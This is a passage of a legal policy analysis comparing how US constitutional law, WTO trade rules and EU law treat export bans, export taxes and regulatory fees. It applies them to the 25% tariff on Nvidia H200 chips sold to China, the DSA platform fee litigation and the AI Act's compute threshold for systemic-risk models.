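Enforcing a subpoena against the administration is much slower than issuing one. The House can hold an official in contempt, but the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute. The House can also ask a court to order compliance, but the administration can appeal. For example, in April 2019 Neal, as chair of the Ways and Means Committee, asked the Treasury for Trump's tax returns under a statute that entitled him to them. He received them in November 2022, a few weeks before his party lost its majority.

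The new majority will find it harder still to repeal the tariff or forbid the sales. Trump can veto a bill to do either, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber, so Democrats would need many Republican votes. Mast's bill shows that some Republicans would restrict the sales, but fewer may want to challenge a tariff.

Someone who can sue could make more immediate use of the documents. H200 shipments to China began around the middle of 2026, and the tariff on a chip can be challenged for two years. Records that a committee obtained and published in 2027 would therefore probably come out in time for a challenge over even the earliest of those chips.

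## How trade law and EU law treat the same measures

Under the US Constitution, Congress may ban chip exports but may not tax them. World trade rules, by contrast, prohibit most export bans but generally let governments tax exports. European Union law has no general rule that favors either bans or taxes. Its courts have let countries tax big companies at higher rates than small ones, but have annulled a fee on large platforms because officials used the wrong procedure to calculate it.

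### Export bans, taxes and fees

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a 1947 treaty that the World Trade Organization (WTO) now administers, contains the main world rules on trade in goods. Article XI prohibits restrictions on exports to other members through quotas, licences or other measures, but exempts "duties, taxes or other charges". The usual economic reason is that a trader can see how large a tax is and decide to pay it, while a filled quota blocks further trade at any price. A licence that officials may refuse at their discretion counts as a restriction, so US chip controls conflict with Article XI unless an exception applies.

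Article VIII requires governments to keep fees for services such as licensing and inspection close to the cost of the service, and bars them from using these fees to raise revenue. In 1988 a GATT panel, a small group of experts that hears a dispute, applied this rule to a US fee for processing imports. At the original rate of 0.22%, an importer paid $22 on a $10,000 shipment and $2,200 on a $1 million shipment, even if both needed the same paperwork. The panel ruled against the United States. Ten years later, the Supreme Court rejected the harbour tax for a similar reason.

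Article I requires governments to treat their trading partners equally. If a government does not tax chip exports to Britain, it must not tax exports of identical chips to any other WTO member, including China.

The table compares these rules with the US Export Clause for chips leaving an American state. It leaves aside the GATT exceptions.

| Measure | Export Clause | GATT |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on exports | Allowed | Prohibited by Article XI |
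| 25% tax on exports to every country | Prohibited | Allowed |
| 25% tax on exports to China only | Prohibited | Prohibited by Article I |
| Flat fee equal to the cost of reviewing a licence | Allowed, though ECRA bans it | Allowed |
| Minimum export price | Probably allowed, because the state collects nothing | Prohibited by Article XI |

### The 25% charge under trade rules

If a WTO panel saw the 25% charge on H200s as a licence fee, the charge would fail under Article VIII of the GATT because it is unrelated to the cost of the review. If the panel saw it as an export tax, the problem would be discrimination under Article I. The tariff does not mention China, and a chip shipped from Taiwan through the United States to Britain might owe it too. But only chips ordered by Chinese buyers have to take that route, and WTO judges have held that Article I also covers rules that look neutral but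 discriminate in practice.

The United States would say that the charge is an import tariff, as it does at home. But in a 1996 agreement on information technology, it promised to charge no import duty on computers, their parts and most chips. A 25% tariff breaks that promise unless an exception applies.

China could also invoke Article V, which exempts goods from customs duties when they only pass through a country on the way to another. This argument resembles the transit claim under the Export Clause. The United States would reply that the chips are not in transit because Nvidia formally imports them for testing.

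Only governments can bring WTO cases, but they do not have to show the kind of injury that American courts require. A WTO ruling would not get Nvidia a refund, because Congress has barred private parties from suing in American courts under the WTO agreements. If the losing country keeps the measure, the winner can ask for permission to retaliate, usually by raising its own tariffs.

### Export duties and minimum prices

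Some countries have given up the freedom to tax exports. When China joined the WTO in 2001, it agreed to drop export taxes on everything except 84 listed products. The United States, the EU and Mexico later challenged its restrictions on nine raw materials, including a 40% duty on coke, a fuel for making steel. In *China – Raw Materials* (2012), the WTO's Appellate Body ruled that the duties broke this promise and that China could not defend them on environmental grounds. The United States made no such promise, so the GATT would allow it to put a 40% duty on all its coke exports.

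China had also set minimum export prices for some of the materials. The panel found that these minimums restricted exports because sellers could not export at lower prices. The Appellate Body set that finding aside because the complaint had not clearly linked each measure to the rule it allegedly broke.

An older case about chips supports the principle. In 1986 Japan agreed with the United States to stop its manufacturers from selling semiconductors abroad too cheaply. Japanese officials then monitored companies' costs and pressed them not to export at prices below cost, and the European Community complained that its buyers were paying more. In 1988 a GATT panel ruled that Japan was restricting exports, even though the officials' guidance was not legally binding.

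A minimum price avoids the American limits on taxes, but a minimum export price lacks the protection that an export tax of the same size would have under the GATT.

Taxes also tend to be easier to defend under EU law. In 2015 the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, held that Scotland's minimum price for alcohol restricted trade between member states. The price was lawful only if higher alcohol taxes could not protect health equally well while restricting trade less. British judges eventually upheld it because it targeted cheap, strong drink in a way that a tax did not. An EU country that set a minimum price for chips would similarly need to explain why a tax would not work as well.

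### The security exception

Article XXI of the GATT allows a member to take "any action which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in certain circumstances. These include "war or other emergency in international relations" and trade in goods that directly or indirectly supply a military establishment.

The United States reads the national security exception as self-judging, meaning that a panel has nothing to decide once a government invokes it. PC Gamer's *China petitions WTO as more countries promise semiconductor sanctions* reports that after China complained about the US chip controls, a spokesperson for the US trade representative told Reuters that the WTO "is not the appropriate forum" for national security issues.

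In *Russia – Traffic in Transit* (2019), the first panel to rule on the exception rejected that reading. Russia had stopped Ukrainian goods from crossing its territory on their way to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. The panel held that it could decide whether an emergency existed, and described an emergency as something like armed conflict, a serious crisis or general instability in or around a state. If one exists, the government mostly decides what its security requires, but it must act in good faith and the measure must have a plausible connection to the emergency. Russia won because its relations with Ukraine since 2014 plainly qualified as an emergency.

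In December 2022, WTO panels ruled against the United States on complaints from China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey about its 2018 steel and aluminium tariffs. The government had imposed them under Section 232, the same statute as the chip tariff, and cited a global surplus of steelmaking capacity. The panels found that the surplus was not grave enough to be an emergency in international relations.

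The basic rules favour a tax over a ban, but the security exception may favour a ban on selling advanced chips to China over the 25% charge. The ban has a better chance of qualifying for the exception than the steel tariffs, because officials can argue that the chips may end up supplying the Chinese military. No panel has tested that argument for AI chips. The 25% charge is harder to defend. The Commerce Department's finding that the United States makes too few chips resembles the argument about steel, and a panel might also doubt that a tariff paid by Nvidia makes a chip less dangerous.

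Even a clear ruling against the United States might have no effect. The WTO normally adopts a panel's report, but not while an appeal is pending. Since December 2019 the Appellate Body has had too few members to hear appeals, because the United States has blocked new appointments. A losing government can therefore prevent adoption indefinitely by appealing. The United States did this with the steel rulings in January 2023, and China did the same later that year after it lost a case over the tariffs it had imposed in response. China and the EU have joined a substitute appeal process with some other members, but the United States has not.

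### China's complaint about the chip controls

China opened a WTO dispute, DS615, on 12 December 2022, two months after the United States introduced broad controls on advanced chips. According to Kanth (2022) in *Trade*, China argued that the United States was stretching the idea of national security too far. The US Trade Representative's record of the case, *Measures on Certain Semiconductor and other Products, and Related Services and Technologies*, lists claims under Articles I and XI of the GATT. Other claims concern how the United States publishes and administers its trade rules, and its obligations on investment, patents and services.

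Russia and Taiwan asked to join the talks. Taiwan pointed out that its companies earned 26% of the world's semiconductor revenue in 2021. USTR reserved the American position on national security in its reply to Taiwan.

A complaining country can usually request a panel after 60 days of talks, so China has been able to request one since February 2023. In January 2026 the US record still listed the dispute as pending and included only papers about the talks. China has little to gain from a ruling that the United States can stall indefinitely by appealing. China may also be wary of a ruling that narrows the security exception, because it restricts its own exports of gallium, germanium and rare earths partly on security grounds.

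DS615 predates both the 15% share and the tariff, so China would probably need a new complaint to challenge either.

### European taxes that rise with size

In 2016 Poland introduced a tax on retailers' monthly sales. The rate was zero on the first 17 million zlotys (about €4 million), 0.8% on sales between 17 million and 170 million, and 1.4% above that. A chain with monthly sales of 50 million zlotys would owe 264,000 (about 0.5%), while one with sales of 500 million would owe 5.84 million (about 1.2%).

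The European Commission, the EU's executive, treated the lower average rate as a subsidy to smaller retailers. EU law generally forbids state aid, which includes tax breaks that favour some companies over others in a comparable position. Identifying a tax break requires knowing what the normal tax is, so the Commission compared the Polish tax with a hypothetical tax at a single rate.

The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected that comparison in *Commission v Poland* (2021). Member states may choose their own tax rates where the EU has not harmonised them, so the rising rates were themselves the normal tax. The court also accepted turnover as a neutral measure and a relevant sign of what a company can afford. The Commission could still win by proving that a country had designed its tax in a manifestly discriminatory way to get around the state aid rules, but it had not proved this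 about Poland.

Nicolaides (2019), in *Multi-rate Turnover Taxes and State Aid*, had argued that turnover is a poor guide to ability to pay and that governments might use turnover taxes to target big companies. A supermarket, for example, can have large sales but small profits. The Court answered that profit is also only a rough guide, and that state aid law does not require a country to choose the more accurate measure.

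Hungary won a parallel case over its tax on advertising revenue, which began with six rates and later had two. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Polish tax on the retail sector and the Hungarian tax* (2021) explains that Hungary could also let companies that made no profit in 2013 deduct half of their earlier losses. According to IFC Review's *Poland and Hungary win at EU court on taxes*, the tax at first took 50% of the largest networks' sales, and critics saw it as an attack on the country's most-watched commercial broadcaster. An American court would compare this tax with the Louisiana newspaper tax, but the EU judges were deciding only whether smaller companies had received state aid. A developer that thought it was being taxed as punishment for its models' answers would have to rely on the right to free expression in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.

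The rulings give an EU country considerable freedom to tax large AI companies at higher rates, as long as it measures size by turnover. A threshold based on training operations is less certain to be lawful, because operations are a poor measure of ability to pay. The country could cite a 2018 ruling on Catalonia's tax on large shops, in which the Court accepted a threshold based on floor area because bigger shops do more environmental harm. The country would have to show that larger training runs likewise create greater risks or costs.

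All 27 governments generally have to agree on EU tax laws, so any one of them could stop an EU-wide compute tax from being adopted.

### The supervisory fee on large platforms

The EU can adopt a charge without unanimity if the charge is part of a regulatory scheme and covers only the cost of supervision. It did this in the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms. Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU pay an annual fee that depends on their number of users and is capped at 0.05% of the provider's worldwide profit, as Euronews (2025) reports.

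Meta and TikTok challenged their 2023 fees under the EU's Digital Services Act. Companies counted their users in different ways, so the European Commission had made its own estimates with data from two outside firms and attached its method to the decision it sent each company. In *TikTok Technology Ltd v European Commission* (2025), the General Court of the European Union accepted that using one method for all companies was fair. But the act requires the Commission to set out its detailed method for calculating fees in a "delegated act", a type of regulation on which it must consult national experts and which the European Parliament or the member states can block. The Commission had avoided that scrutiny by putting the method in individual decisions, so the court annulled the decisions for both companies on 10 September 2025.

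The companies did not get their money back, because the judges had found nothing wrong with the duty to pay and immediate refunds could have left the Commission short of money for supervision. The judges kept the annulled decisions in effect until the Commission corrects the error, for at most 12 months after the judgment becomes final. By contrast, an American exporter that wins under the Export Clause can expect a refund, because the government had no right to impose the charge.

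The European Commission appealed in Meta's case on 20 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission filed appeal against General Court judgment concerning Digital Services Act*. It also appealed in TikTok's case, and because the appeals are pending, the 12 months have not started. Brandstätter and Bertuzzi's *EU deprioritizes setting out key calculation of tech company user numbers* reported in February 2026 that setting out the method was no longer a priority for the Commission. By the end of March, the Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) listed eleven open cases about the fees, including challenges from Google, Amazon and Zalando.

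To see why the method matters for AI, suppose the EU charged two developers a combined €10 million a year for supervision, split in proportion to their training compute. One reports 4 × 10^26 operations and the other 10^26, so they pay €8 million and €2 million. Officials then decide that computing used to generate training data also counts, which doubles the second developer's total. Its fee rises to €3.3 million and the first developer's falls to €6.7 million. A rule on what counts as compute can therefore change fees by more than a change in the overall rate. If the law creating the fee were structured like the Digital Services Act, the Commission would have to adopt that rule through the procedure it skipped.

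A fee of this kind would do little to slow AI development. The Commission charged all the large platforms a total of €54.8 million in 2025. It spent €15.7 million less on supervision that year than it had forecast, and must take the surplus into account when it estimates its costs for 2027. The Star's *Meta, TikTok win challenge against EU tech fees, forcing regulators to recalculate* (2025) quotes Meta's further complaint that loss-making companies pay nothing. Under the same profit-based cap, an AI developer that was losing money would owe nothing, however large its models were.

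### The AI Act's compute threshold

The EU already uses compute to decide which models to regulate more strictly. Under its AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer's duties then include evaluating the model, reducing its risks, reporting serious incidents and protecting it from theft (Insurance Journal, 2025).

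The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. The European Commission's *Article 52* lets the developer argue in that notice that the model, "exceptionally", poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. A developer might argue that its model used a great deal of computing to become good at translation and little else. The developer bears the burden of proof, and if the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, the model remains classed as a systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel, according to provisions reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman.

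A developer that loses this argument can ask the General Court to annul the Commission's decision. No such case appears to have led to a ruling. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk but not the arguments developers submit, so a developer may have contested the presumption privately.

The closest guide is the Digital Markets Act, which presumes that very large platforms are "gatekeepers" and, in almost the same words, lets them rebut the presumption. TikTok's owner, ByteDance, tried to do so and lost in 2024. Meta partly succeeded in June 2026, in the General Court of the European Union's *Meta Platforms, Inc. v European Commission* (2026). The Commission had relied on thresholds of 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users, according to Agence Europe's *General Court annuls designation of Meta as gatekeeper only as regards Marketplace* (2026). The court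 upheld the designation for Messenger but annulled the one for Marketplace because the Commission had not given sufficient reasons, according to Digital Watch's *EU court annuls Meta Marketplace designation*. A developer's best chance may likewise be to submit detailed evidence and show that the Commission failed to answer it.

Challenging the threshold itself would be harder. When the EU legislates on complex economic or technical matters, the Court of Justice usually asks only whether a measure is manifestly inappropriate for its aim. It used that test to uphold price caps on mobile calls made abroad in 2010 and a ban on menthol cigarettes in 2016. Judges would look more closely at a rule that seriously limited free expression. In other cases, a price measure does not start with the advantage over a ban that it has in American speech cases.
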